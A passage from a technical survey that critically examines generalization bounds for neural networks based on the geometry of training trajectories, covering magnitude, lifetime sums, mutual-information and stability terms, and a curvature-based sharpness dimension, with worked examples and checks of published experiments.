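The path that visits the vectors in order connects all of them, so their minimum spanning tree cannot be longer than this path. For plain SGD and Euclidean distance, this means E₁ is at most the learning rate times the sum of the gradient norms over the stored part of the trajectory.

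### Magnitude

Magnitude began as a measure of biodiversity, where it gives an effective number of species. For a trajectory, we choose a scale s and give each vector a a weight β(a) so that

Σ_b exp(−s · ρ(a, b)) · β(b) = 1 for every a,

where ρ is the distance and the sum runs over all vectors b, including a itself. The exponential is a similarity, equal to 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The magnitude is the sum of the weights.

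For two vectors at distance d, both weights must be equal by symmetry, so β + exp(−sd) · β = 1. The magnitude is then

2β = 2 / (1 + exp(−sd)).

The magnitude of two vectors is 1.005 when sd is 0.01, so they count as almost one vector. It is 1.46 when sd is 1, and 1.99 when sd is 5. With three points, two close together and one far away, the magnitude rises from about 1 to about 2 and then to 3 as the scale grows. A thousand nearly identical vectors far from everything else have a total weight of about 1, so each contributes almost nothing.

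Weights can also be negative. Take a centre and four leaves, with each leaf ln 2 (about 0.69) from the centre and 2 ln 2 from the other leaves. At s = 1, the similarity is 1/2 between the centre and a leaf and 1/4 between two leaves. Write c for the centre's weight and b for each leaf's weight. The equations are

c + 4 · (b/2) = 1 for the centre, and c/2 + b + 3 · (b/4) = 1 for each leaf.

The solution is b = 2/3 and c = −1/3. The centre's weight is negative because the leaves' weighted similarities to the centre add up to 4/3, and the total must be 1. The magnitude is 4 · (2/3) − 1/3 = 7/3. The positive magnitude adds only the positive weights, which gives 8/3.

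Such a configuration can occur under the loss-based distance. With two training examples, the centre could be a network with a loss of 2 on both, and each leaf could be a network whose loss is 2 ln 2 higher or lower on one example and still 2 on the other.

### Magnitude dimension and the small-network experiments

In *Metric Space Magnitude and Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Andreeva, Limbeck and colleagues (2023) were the first to propose using magnitude for training trajectories, though they still used it to define a dimension. The magnitude dimension of a trajectory W is the limit of log Mag(sW) / log s as s grows, where Mag(sW) is the magnitude of W at scale s. They showed that, for closed and bounded sets of parameter vectors, it equals the PH dimension whenever the limit exists. It can therefore replace the PH dimension in the bound of Birdal and colleagues, but it shares the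 weakness of being zero for any finite set, because the magnitude levels off at the number of points. In practice, they plotted log magnitude against log scale, picked the longest straight part by hand, and used its slope.

They trained fully connected networks with 5 and 7 layers on MNIST, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 100 and several learning rates. For each window of 1,000 iterations, they computed the magnitude dimension of the parameter vectors and compared it with test accuracy. A lower dimension went with higher accuracy, more clearly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the PH dimension. On simulated heavy-tailed paths, the estimates tracked the true dimension but were about 0.3 too low.

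They also looked at the magnitude itself, which they call the effective number of models. At the smallest of their four scales, it was about 2 for 1,000 vectors from a window with high test accuracy and about 10 for those from the window with the lowest accuracy. They interpret this as clustering, in which training gradually gathers the parameter vectors into a few groups.

These results are weak evidence about the generalization gap, because the windows come from different stages of training. Early on, the parameters move quickly and test accuracy is low, so magnitude and accuracy would be related even if magnitude only tracked the progress of training. Training accuracy is also low then, so the gap is usually small. A measure that falls as test accuracy rises could therefore also fall as the gap grows.

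### The positive-magnitude bound

Andreeva and colleagues then proved a bound for finite trajectories. For any scale s > 0, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

G(W) ≤ (2/s) · log PMag(LsW) + sB²/n + 3B · √( [I(S, W) + log(1/ζ)] / (2n) ).

PMag(LsW) is the positive magnitude after multiplying all distances by L · s. The last term is the same as in the lifetime-sum bound, and the first two come from a new bound on Rademacher complexity. With L = 1, the proof goes as follows:

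1. Draw a random sign for each training example, and let a be the vector in W whose losses correlate best with the signs.
2. Write down the weighting equation for a. Dropping the negative weights can only increase the sum, so the sum over positive weights is at least 1.
3. The distance between a and any other vector b is at least the difference between their correlations with the signs. Replacing the distance by this difference gives an upper bound on the exponential of a's correlation (multiplied by s): a sum of the same exponentials for every b, each multiplied by b's positive weight.
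4. Average over the random signs. Each b is now a fixed vector, chosen without looking at the signs, so a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) bounds its average exponential by exp(s²B²/(2n)). The positive weights add up to the positive magnitude.
5. Take logarithms and divide by s.

The theorem uses positive magnitude because Steps 3 and 4 replace exponentials with upper bounds, and multiplying an upper bound by a negative weight would turn it into a lower bound. If every weight were 1, the argument would give the usual result for a finite set, with the number of vectors in place of PMag.

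Ordinary magnitude equals positive magnitude once s is large enough to make every weight positive. In the example with four leaves, this happens at about s = 1.6. The theorem does not cover ordinary magnitude at smaller scales, although ordinary magnitude sometimes did better than positive magnitude in experiments on graph networks.

### The choice of scale

The obvious theoretical choice is s = √n, which makes the first two terms shrink at the rate 1/√n if the positive magnitude stays bounded. For 50,000 training examples, s is about 224. With B = L = 1, those two terms then add up to 2.5 percentage points if the positive magnitude is 10, and to 8.1 if it is 5,000. Tuci and colleagues use a stability assumption instead of the mutual information. If replacing one training example changes the losses by an amount of order 1/n, they obtain a scale of order n^(1/3), which is about 37 for the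 same 50,000 examples, ignoring constants.

Andreeva and colleagues also tried s = 0.01, which sometimes worked better than √n. With Euclidean distances on a vision transformer, positive magnitude had a granulated Kendall coefficient Ψ of 0.63 at s = 0.01 and 0.18 at √n. On a graph network, Ψ was 0.35 at s = 0.01 and 0.74 at √n. When they tried intermediate scales on the vision transformer, the correlation was stable at large scales and varied more at small ones.

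They suggest that small scales may work because positive magnitude tends to 1 as s shrinks, which could keep the first term finite. This holds for two vectors, where the first term tends to the distance between them when L = 1. But it fails for the centre and four leaves. There the leaf weights tend to 1/2 and the centre's weight to −1, so the positive magnitude tends to 2, and the term (2/s) · log 2 grows without limit. At s = 0.01 the first term is 200 · log PMag, which exceeds 1 unless the positive magnitude is below about 1.005.

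Part of the problem is that the effect of s depends on the distances. The theorem multiplies distances by L · s, but L is unknown for Euclidean distance and the experiments use s alone, so √n is not necessarily the scale that follows from the theorem. If s is too large for the distances in a run, nearly every vector counts separately and the magnitude is close to 5,000 whatever the shape of the trajectory. If s is too small, the whole trajectory counts as roughly one point. A fixed scale may therefore be reasonable for one set of runs and uninformative for another.

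### Computing the measures

Storing 5,000 parameter vectors from the smallest vision transformer, which has 2.7 million parameters, takes about 54 gigabytes. Andreeva and colleagues therefore use sparse random projections to shorten the vectors before computing Euclidean distances. Each vector is multiplied by a random matrix of mostly zeros. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that enough random combinations of the coordinates preserve all pairwise distances to within a chosen tolerance, here 5%. The number of combinations required depends on the number of vectors and the tolerance, not on the number of parameters.

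Andreeva and colleagues suspect that this projection partly explains why Euclidean distances did worse on transformers, but it probably explains little for lifetime sums. If every distance changes by at most 5%, so does the length of every tree, and therefore the length of the shortest one. So two runs can swap ranks only if their lifetime sums are within about 10% of each other.

The loss-based distance would require 250 million evaluations for 5,000 networks and 50,000 training examples, so Andreeva and colleagues use a random 10% of the examples (9% for two transformers on CIFAR-100, because of memory limits). In a test on one vision transformer, lifetime sums and magnitude changed little when they varied this fraction.

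The sampling could matter more for the 0–1 loss near 100% training accuracy, where networks disagree on very few examples. If two networks differ on five of the 50,000 examples, a random 10% sample misses all five about 59% of the time, and the networks then appear identical.

The giotto-ph library computes the lifetime sum from the distances using persistent homology. Computing magnitude requires solving the weighting equations, a system of 5,000 equations with 5,000 unknowns. Inverting the similarity matrix with the simplest method takes on the order of 5,000³, or 125 billion, operations. Andreeva and colleagues instead use the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step. Each step multiplies the matrix by a vector, which takes about 25 million multiplications.

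Its errors may affect positive magnitude more than ordinary magnitude, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum of all the weights but not in the sum of only the positive ones. The weights are also harder to compute at very small scales, where all the similarities are close to 1 and the equations become almost identical.

Using fewer vectors also saves work. Tuci and colleagues sample 1,500 of the 5,000, which reduces the number of pairs from 12.5 million to 1.1 million. Sampling changes the lifetime sum and can increase it, even though fewer points remain. For example, the tree on the centre and four leaves has length 4 ln 2, about 2.8, but removing the centre increases the length to 6 ln 2, about 4.2. Sampling preserves the order of the runs only if it changes their sums by similar factors.

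*Approximating Metric Magnitude of Point Sets* (Andreeva, Ward and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method for computing the weights. It starts with every weight at 1, computes the left-hand side of each weighting equation, divides each weight by its own equation's result, and repeats. On 10,000 random points in a plane, it settled in fewer than 20 rounds. The weights always stay positive, so the method can't find a solution with negative ones. For the centre and four leaves, the centre's weight shrinks to zero and the total approaches 16/7, slightly below the true magnitude of 7/3 and well below the positive magnitude of 8/3. In the paper's experiments, though, the total always converged towards the true magnitude.

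They used their faster methods to extend the trajectories of a vision transformer from 5,000 to 10,000 vectors, across 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Ψ rose from 0.79 to 0.88 for positive magnitude and from 0.65 to 0.79 for ordinary magnitude. This suggests that 5,000 vectors may be too few, although the evidence comes from only one network and one dataset.

Even with these shortcuts, the measures take a lot of computation. Andreeva and colleagues ran the transformer experiments on 18 graphics processors, and for one graph network they did not have time to finish the Euclidean runs at the smallest and largest batch sizes.

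### Distance concentration in high dimensions

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, argue that persistent homology generally fails to give meaningful measurements in high-dimensional spaces because nearly all distances become similar. For independent random points, under a mild condition, the difference between the largest and smallest distances becomes negligible relative to the smallest as the dimension grows. A spanning tree on such points would have edges of nearly equal length, so it would reveal little about how the points are arranged.

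Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for noisy data in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*. They add independent noise to every coordinate of a fixed number of points and let the number of coordinates, d, grow. If the noise has variance ν in each coordinate, it alone puts any two points about √(2νd) apart. With a million coordinates and ν = 1, two points originally 1 apart end up about 1,414.21 apart, and two originally 10 apart end up about 1,414.25 apart. The scales at which clusters merge therefore mostly reflect the noise.

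Neither result applies directly to a training trajectory, because each parameter vector is the previous one plus a small step, so the vectors are not independent. In a high-dimensional random walk with independent steps of length 1, vectors separated by k steps are about √k apart, so over 5,000 vectors the distances range from 1 to about 71. Burfitt and colleagues also exempt structures of sufficiently low dimension, and their argument concerns the space of a network's inputs. Even for inputs, their figure for the CIFAR-10 images implies that the most distant pair is about 11 times as far apart as the closest, so real images are far from the limit in which all distances are equal.

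Available measurements also suggest that distances along a trajectory stay unequal. If they were all equal, the length of the spanning tree would be proportional to the number of points, the slope in the PH dimension estimate would be 1, and the estimated dimension would be infinite. The dimensions Birdal and colleagues found for LeNet-5 correspond to slopes between 0.69 and 0.76, while a random walk would have a slope of about 0.5. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) likewise describes fluctuations late in training as exploration of a structured object, not merely noise, but this interprets correlations with the generalization gap and doesn't test the distances.

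In the random walk, each vector's nearest neighbours are almost always the ones just before and after it, so the spanning tree is practically the path itself and the lifetime sum is practically the total length of the steps. Topology then adds practically nothing to a measurement of step sizes. Near a minimum, the gradient pulls the parameters back, so a real trajectory may return close to earlier vectors and have a tree shorter than its path. Comparing the two lengths would show how much information the tree adds.

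## The dependence between trajectory and training data in the bounds

The lifetime-sum and positive-magnitude bounds end with the same term, 3B · √( [I(S, W) + log(1/ζ)] / (2n) ), which doesn't involve the shape of the trajectory. This term accounts for the trajectory's dependence on the training data.

### A trajectory that memorizes its sample

Suppose training produces a lookup table, a classifier that is right on every example in the training sample S and wrong on everything else, and the optimizer then stops moving, so W contains a single vector. The lifetime sum is 0, the positive magnitude is 1, and the Rademacher complexity is 0 because, with only one model, none can be chosen to fit the random signs. All three are at their lowest possible values, but the generalization gap is 100 percentage points if new examples never repeat those in S.

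The classical proof fails at symmetrization, the step that compares the training sample with a second, fresh sample. If W is fixed in advance, swapping an example between the two samples makes no statistical difference, so the proof can represent the swaps with random signs and show that the expected worst-case gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity. With the lookup table, a swap does make a difference, because it replaces an example the table contains with one it doesn't.

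### Total mutual information

Total mutual information measures how far a trajectory is from being independent of its sample. Let S′ be a fresh sample of the same size, independent of W. Then

I(S, W) = log sup_A ( P[(S, W) ∈ A] / P[(S′, W) ∈ A] ),

where A ranges over all events that involve a sample and a trajectory. If W ignores the data, every ratio is 1 and the term is 0. If W reveals the answers to k independent yes/no questions about the sample, each equally likely to be yes or no, and nothing else, the term is k · log 2. With 50,000 training examples and B = 1, the last term of the bound reaches 14 percentage points at about 300 answers and 100 points at about 16,000 (ignoring ζ).

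Any single event gives a lower bound on the total mutual information. Let A be the event that every network in W classifies the whole sample correctly. Suppose that training always achieves this, with a test accuracy of 85.75% as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Then A has probability 1 for the sample the networks were trained on and 0.8575ⁿ for a fresh one. The total mutual information is therefore at least n · log(1/0.8575), or about 7,700 for n = 50,000. This makes the last term at least 83 percentage points, although the real gap is 14. Ordinary mutual information is an average and is never larger than the total version, but it has the same lower bound here.

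The term can also be infinite when the generalization gap is tiny. Suppose the examples are numbers between 0 and 1 from a continuous distribution, the loss is (w − z)²/2, and training takes one full-batch gradient step of size η from w = 0. The new parameter is η times the sample average. It equals η times the average of its own sample with probability 1, but of a fresh sample with probability 0, so the ratio of these probabilities is infinite. Yet the average of many numbers generalizes very well. Random batches don't make the term finite, because SGD can produce only finitely many trajectories from a given starting point and sample in a given number of steps. On a real computer, finite precision keeps the term finite, but not necessarily small.

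### PAC-Bayesian bounds for random sets

*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* provides the framework behind this term. PAC-Bayesian theory usually deals with random parameter vectors. One fixes a distribution over them before seeing the data (the prior), training produces another (the posterior), and the bound grows with the distance between the two. The paper replaces vectors with sets. Its prior π is a distribution over whole trajectories, and its posterior ρ_S is the distribution of trajectories that the optimizer produces from S. The main proof goes as follows:

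1. Draw W from the prior, independently of S. Symmetrization now works, so the expected value of G(W) − 2 · Rad(W) is at most 0, where Rad is the Rademacher complexity.
2. Replacing one training example changes this difference by at most 3B/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its mean, then shows that the expected value of exp(λ · [G(W) − 2 · Rad(W)]) is at most exp(9λ²B²/(8n)) for any λ > 0.
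3. Switch from the prior to the posterior. This adds the logarithm of ρ_S(W)/π(W), which compares how likely the trajectory is under the two distributions.
4. Divide by λ. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

G(W) ≤ 2 · Rad(W) + [log(ρ_S(W)/π(W)) + log(1/ζ)] / λ + 9λB²/(8n).

The prior can't depend on the sample, but it can be the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. With this prior, the logarithm in step 3 is at most I(S, W), and choosing the best λ turns the last two terms into the square root at the start of this section. Andreeva and colleagues then bound the Rademacher complexity by the lifetime sum or the positive magnitude.

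The framework does give a computable term for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, in which the optimizer adds Gaussian noise to every step. The prior can then be the same process without the gradients. Each step moves the center of a Gaussian by η times the gradient, which adds to the term an amount proportional to η times the squared gradient norm, divided by the noise level. This amount grows without limit as the noise level goes to zero, so the result doesn't apply to plain SGD.

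### Experiments without the dependence term

Because no one can compute the dependence term for SGD or Adam, the experiments leave it out and correlate the generalization gap with the trajectory's complexity alone.

Correlating a shape measure with the generalization gap doesn't test the bound, which would remain true if the correlation were zero or negative. For example, changing the batch size could lengthen the spanning tree and still reduce the gap, if it also made the trajectory less dependent on the data. A positive correlation is also hard to interpret. Among networks with 100% training accuracy, the lower bound on the missing dependence term, n · log(1/accuracy), rises as test accuracy falls, so the term probably tends to be larger where the gap is larger. A shape measure could correlate with the gap only because it varies with that term.

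In *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-Dependent Rademacher Complexity* (2023), Sachs, van Erven and colleagues cite a proof that the existing information-theoretic frameworks cannot give the best possible convergence rates for gradient descent. They propose an alternative bound that measures the complexity of what the algorithm can produce, without depending directly on the one sample used in training. Tuci and colleagues consider a similar construction impractical because it would take a number of training runs exponential in n.

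### Random set stability

Tuci and colleagues (July 2025, revised January 2026) replace the mutual information with a stability assumption. An algorithm is stable if changing a few training examples barely changes the losses of the model it produces. Their paper extends this idea from one model to a trajectory.

Run training on S, and again on a sample S′ that differs from S in J examples, with the same batch order and other randomness U. Some rule picks a vector w from the first trajectory, and the rule may look at S (it could pick the vector with the largest gap). The algorithm is random set stable with parameter βₙ if it is always possible to pick a partner w′ from the second trajectory such that

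E_U |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w′, z)| ≤ J · βₙ for every example z.

The partner needn't come from the same iteration, so a run that visits similar models earlier or later still counts as stable.

The two earlier examples show how βₙ differs from mutual information. For the lookup table, swapping one example changes the loss on that example from 0 to 1, so βₙ is at least 1 and the bound is useless, as it should be. In the averaging example, swapping one number moves the parameter by at most η/n. For learning rates up to 1, βₙ is therefore at most η/n, even though the mutual information is infinite.

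Known results about single iterates imply the new assumption. Suppose swapping one example moves the k-th parameter vector by at most δₖ on average, and the loss is L-Lipschitz. The rule could pick any of the T vectors, so Tuci and colleagues add up the possible changes and get βₙ ≤ L · (δ₁ + … + δ_T). For smooth, convex losses, δₖ is of order k/n, which makes βₙ of order T²/n in the worst case. With 5,000 stored vectors and 50,000 examples, T²/n is 500, far above the largest possible loss of 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the constants are tiny. For non-convex losses, they prove stability for a version of SGD that keeps the parameters inside a ball and shrinks the learning rate at least as fast as c/k. Neither result covers Adam, which they use in their experiments.

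### Splitting the sample

The key lemma divides the n training examples into K groups of J, so that n = JK, and bounds the expected worst-case gap:

E[G(W)] ≤ 2 · E[Rad_J(W)] + 2Jβₙ.

Rad_J is the Rademacher complexity of the trajectory measured on J fresh examples. The proof of the lemma compares the original trajectory with the one training would produce if one group's J examples were replaced with new ones. By stability, the new trajectory contains a vector with losses similar to those of the worst vector on the original. Using this once for the expected loss and once for the training loss adds 2Jβₙ to the bound. The new trajectory doesn't depend on the group's original examples, so symmetrization applies to them. Every group gives the same result on average.

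Larger groups lower the Rademacher complexity, roughly as 1/√J, but increase the stability term. With J = n and a fixed set, for which βₙ = 0, the lemma reduces to the classical bound. With J = 1 and a single trained network, it gives the usual stability bound up to a factor of 2. With J = 1, a whole trajectory and the 0–1 loss, the expected worst-case gap is at most 2βₙ plus the share of fresh examples on which some networks in the trajectory are right and others wrong.

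Balancing the two terms gives J of order βₙ^(−2/3) and a bound of order βₙ^(1/3). The version with lifetime sums is

E[G(W)] ≤ βₙ^(1/3) · ( 2 + 2B + 2B · E√( 2 · log(1 + K_α · E_α) ) ),

where K_α is the constant K from the earlier lifetime-sum bound, except that L may now vary with the trajectory. There is a similar bound for positive magnitude. In the earlier bounds, dependence and complexity were separate terms in a sum. Here stability multiplies complexity, so a complex trajectory costs less when training is stable.

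If βₙ is of order 1/n, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. It also holds only on average over training samples and runs, whereas the mutual information bounds hold with high probability for a particular sample and run. The theorem requires the loss to be Lipschitz only along each trajectory, and it uses Euclidean distance. The loss-based distance compares networks on the training examples, which doesn't control their losses on the fresh examples in Rad_J. The survey by Leroux and colleagues states the stability bound for fractal dimension with the loss-based distance, but Tuci and colleagues prove it for Euclidean distance.

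Leroux and colleagues consider stability the only known approach when the mutual information cannot be controlled. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* makes the same stability assumption, also with a Lipschitz loss, for the set that training eventually settles into.

### Estimated bounds for two networks

Tuci and colleagues estimated βₙ for a vision transformer with about 1.2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, and for GraphSAGE, a graph network with about 0.2 million parameters, on handwritten digits converted into graphs. They trained each model to convergence, then fine-tuned it on unseen data for 500 iterations. They repeated the fine-tuning with the same random seed but with 50 of the training examples replaced. For each network in the first run, they found the closest match in the second, and took the largest remaining difference in loss. They averaged the results over five seeds.

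To get a bound, they did not use a topological measure. By Massart's lemma, a set of T models with losses between 0 and 1 has a Rademacher complexity of at most √(2 · log T / J) on J examples. This turns the key lemma into

2 · √(2 · log T / J) + 2Jβₙ, with T = 500.

The table shows their results for the 0–1 loss, with gaps and bounds in percentage points. The last column gives the smallest value of the formula over all J.

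| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | βₙ × 10⁴ | Worst-case gap | Reported bound | Bound at best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 4.72 | 10.24 | 104.43 | 68 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 5.52 | 12.84 | 105.24 | 72 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 2.16 | 7.16 | 68.47 | 53 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 2.24 | 6.36 | 68.67 | 53 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 2.56 | 5.48 | 75.63 | 56 |
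| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 2.64 | 5.20 | 75.79 | 56 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 0.64 | 4.60 | 47.79 | 35 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 0.80 | 4.84 | 48.59 | 38 |

The last two columns differ because the paper's expression for the best J contains (log T)^(−1/3), while minimizing the formula gives (log T)^(1/3). The reported bounds match values of J between 50 and 250, which are too small. The best J is calculated here without requiring that J divide n, which makes little difference. The learning rates are also uncertain, since the paper's text gives 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

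Six of the eight reported bounds are below 100 points, and all eight are below 100 when the best J is used. Tuci and colleagues describe this as the first full estimate of a bound on the worst-case gap. The reported bounds are 8 to 15 times as large as the measured gaps, and the bounds at the best J are about 6 to 11 times as large.

The true bounds are probably larger, because the estimates of βₙ are optimistic, as Tuci and colleagues acknowledge. The definition requires the losses to be close on every possible example, but they checked only 500 training examples and 500 unseen ones. The algorithm in their appendix also averages the differences over the examples instead of taking the largest. The estimate in the last row, where all five seeds gave 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, is consistent with this, since matched networks that differ on 2 of 500 examples would give that value after dividing by the 50 replacements.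 If matched networks differed in a tenth of runs on even one kind of example, βₙ would be at least 0.002, and the bound would be about 110 points even at the best J.

Setting J = 1 in the lemma gives another check on the estimate of βₙ. In the first row, 2βₙ is 0.09 points and the gap is 10.24. If the estimate is right, the networks along the trajectory must switch between right and wrong on about 10% of fresh examples within 500 iterations. The paper doesn't report this percentage, but if it is lower, βₙ must be larger than the estimate.

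The setting also favours stability, since both runs start from the same trained weights and take only 500 steps. Two full training runs would have more time to diverge.

Within each model, the row with the smaller βₙ also has the smaller gap in five of the six pairs of rows. This mostly reflects the learning rate. βₙ and the gap move together in all four comparisons where only the learning rate changes, but in only two of the four where only the batch size changes. In the other two, they move in opposite directions. Since T is the same in every row, the bound contains nothing about the shape of the trajectories.

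βₙ is also less convenient than a measure computed from a single run. It requires a second run for each seed and labelled examples that were not used for training. With 500 such examples, one could estimate the test accuracy directly to within about 4.5 points.

### Lifetime sums as the training set grows

In a second experiment, Tuci and colleagues computed lifetime sums for the same two models, fine-tuned for 5,000 iterations with four learning rates, four batch sizes and five training set sizes. At a fixed learning rate, E₁ increased with the number of training examples n, then appeared to level off. The generalization gap usually shrinks with more data, so among networks trained on different amounts of data, a larger E₁ need not mean a larger gap.

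For each training set size n, they fitted a line to E₁ as a function of the gap. As n grew, the line became steeper but the correlation became weaker, especially for GraphSAGE. They suggest that larger training sets may weaken the correlation by making it harder to reach a local minimum.

They consider the steeper slope strong support for their theorem. If βₙ shrinks as n grows, a given gap requires a larger lifetime sum. But the theorem only sets a minimum for the lifetime sum at each gap and doesn't predict a slope. The slope would also rise if more data compressed the range of gaps while the lifetime sums stayed equally spread out. Positive magnitude behaved like E₁ at larger scales, but at a scale of 0.01 its slope hardly changed with n.

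## Sharpness dimension, computed from curvature instead of the path

All the shape measures described so far need thousands of stored parameter vectors. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci et al., April 2026) defines a sharpness dimension that can be estimated from the curvature of the loss at a single vector near the end of training. This dimension depends on how strongly an optimizer step stretches or shrinks small regions of parameter space. In the paper's tests, it often tracked the generalization gap at least as well as PH dimension and lifetime sums.

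### The edge of stability

With one parameter, the curvature of the loss is its second derivative. With d parameters, the second derivatives form a d × d matrix, the Hessian H, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. Suppose two runs of gradient descent are at slightly different points. One step multiplies the difference between them by the Jacobian of the step,

J = I − ηH,

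where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with curvature a, the factor is 1 − ηa. This is below −1 when a exceeds 2/η, so nearby points then move apart.

For η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, so a difference of 0.001 shrinks and changes sign at every step. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and the same difference grows in size to about 0.12 after 50 steps and 14 after 100, if the curvature stays constant. A curvature of −10 gives a factor of +1.1, which stretches the difference at the same rate, and negative curvature does this to some degree at any learning rate.

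Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η tends to increase the largest curvature until it reaches 2/η, where it hovers. They call this regime the edge of stability. In one run with η = 0.01, the parameters began to oscillate more and more widely once the curvature passed 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the curvature immediately started rising towards the new threshold. They do not claim that the largest curvature is related to generalization.

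With small batches, the largest curvature of the full training loss usually settles below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient stays near 2/η instead. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found a similar regime during much of training in language models with 43 to 787 million parameters, but not at small batch sizes or after large cuts in the learning rate. They also found negative curvature across their runs, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature.

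### Bounded wandering and random attractors

*Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) proves that, under mild conditions, gradient descent with learning rate η almost never converges to a stationary point with a curvature above 2/η. The parameters can still stay bounded if the loss flattens out further away, because the gradients there are too small to push them much further. For example, gradient descent with η = 2/39 diverges on the loss 20x² + y², whose largest curvature is 40. Applying tanh to this loss barely changes it near the minimum but flattens it further away, so the parameters stay bounded at the same learning rate.

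Inside such a region, the movement can be chaotic. For example, with a single parameter w, loss (4/3)w³ − (3/2)w² and η = 1, each step moves w to 4w(1 − w), which stays between 0 and 1 if w starts there. The minimum at w = 3/4 has curvature 3, above the threshold of 2, so almost no run settles there. Runs that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 are at 0.55 and 0.15 after 12 steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks without nonlinear activations can reach chaos by period doubling, in which the loss oscillates between two values, then four, then eight, and so on.

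SGD uses random batches, so we define its random attractor for one fixed infinite sequence of batches, ω, that extends into the past. We start runs from every point of a bounded region at some time in the past and train them all on the same batches up to the present. The random attractor A(ω) is the closed, bounded set that contains, in the limit, where these runs end up as we move the starting time further back, whatever bounded region we chose. Training on the next batch then moves the whole set.

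A training trajectory W contains the positions of one run at many times, while a random attractor contains the possible present positions of runs with different starting points. In the earlier Cantor set example, the distance between two runs with the same batches shrinks by a factor of three at every step, so the attractor is a single point, even though one run moves over the whole Cantor set.

An attractor can also have a positive dimension without chaos. Suppose a loss has minima at −1 and 1 with a hump between them, and the learning rate is small. Every run settles at one point, but the attractor is the whole interval from −1 to 1, because after any number of steps, runs that started close enough to the top of the hump are still on their way down. *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) makes the same point about a similar system.

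### From stretching rates to a dimension

A step turns a tiny ball of parameter vectors into an ellipsoid. The singular values of its Jacobian, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, are the factors by which the step stretches or shrinks the ball along the ellipsoid's axes. For SGD, they are the values |1 − ηa| for all the curvatures a of the current batch's loss, sorted from largest to smallest. The k-th stretching rate is

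λₖ = E[ sup ln σₖ(ω, w) ],

where the supremum is over all w in A(ω) and the expectation is over batch sequences. A positive rate means stretching and a negative rate means shrinking. The sum λ₁ + … + λₖ limits how fast k-dimensional volumes can grow on average. Let j be the largest number for which this sum is not negative. The sharpness dimension is

dim_S = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|.

It is 0 if λ₁ is negative, and d if the sum of all d rates is not negative.

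For example, the rates 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.5 have partial sums 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3. The third sum is the last that isn't negative, so j = 3 and the dimension is 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4. Three-dimensional volumes can grow by up to 22% per step, while four-dimensional ones shrink by at least 26%.

The formula comes from the Lyapunov dimension, an upper bound on the Hausdorff dimension of an invariant set (*A short survey on Lyapunov dimension for finite dimensional dynamical systems*, 2015). Lyapunov exponents measure growth over many steps, but the λₖ measure growth in a single step at the worst point on the attractor. In the chaotic example, λ₁ is ln 4 because a step stretches differences fourfold at w = 0, although a typical run stretches them only twofold per step in the long run.

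Computing the sharpness dimension from single steps can make it much too high. Suppose a model has two parameters and two training examples, and SGD uses one example at a time. A step on the first example multiplies differences in the first parameter by 1.2 and in the second by 0.4, and a step on the second example does the reverse. The rates are ln 1.2 = 0.18 and ln 0.4 = −0.92, so the sharpness dimension is 1.2. In the long run, though, differences in each parameter are multiplied by both factors equally often, and 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the differences shrink. All runs with the same batches converge to one point, so the attractor has dimension 0.

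### The bound and its proof

For a loss between 0 and B with Lipschitz constant L, the theorem in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* gives, with probability at least 1 − ζ − γ and for all sufficiently small δ,

G(A) ≤ 2Lδ + 2B · √( 4 · dim_S · log(1/δ) / n ) + [I(S, A) + log(1/ζ)] / √n + CB²/√n.

C is a constant, and the largest allowed δ depends on n and γ. The proof shows that the box dimension of the attractor is at most dim_S, and then uses a known covering bound:

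1. Cover the attractor with small balls of radius r.
2. Apply one optimizer step. Each ball becomes almost an ellipsoid with half-axes rσ₁, rσ₂, …, with an error of order r².
3. Cover each ellipsoid with balls whose radius is about its half-axis number j + 1. The shorter axes then need no extra balls.
4. These balls cover the attractor at the next time step, which has the same distribution as before. Repeat, and compare how fast the number of balls grows with how fast their radius shrinks.

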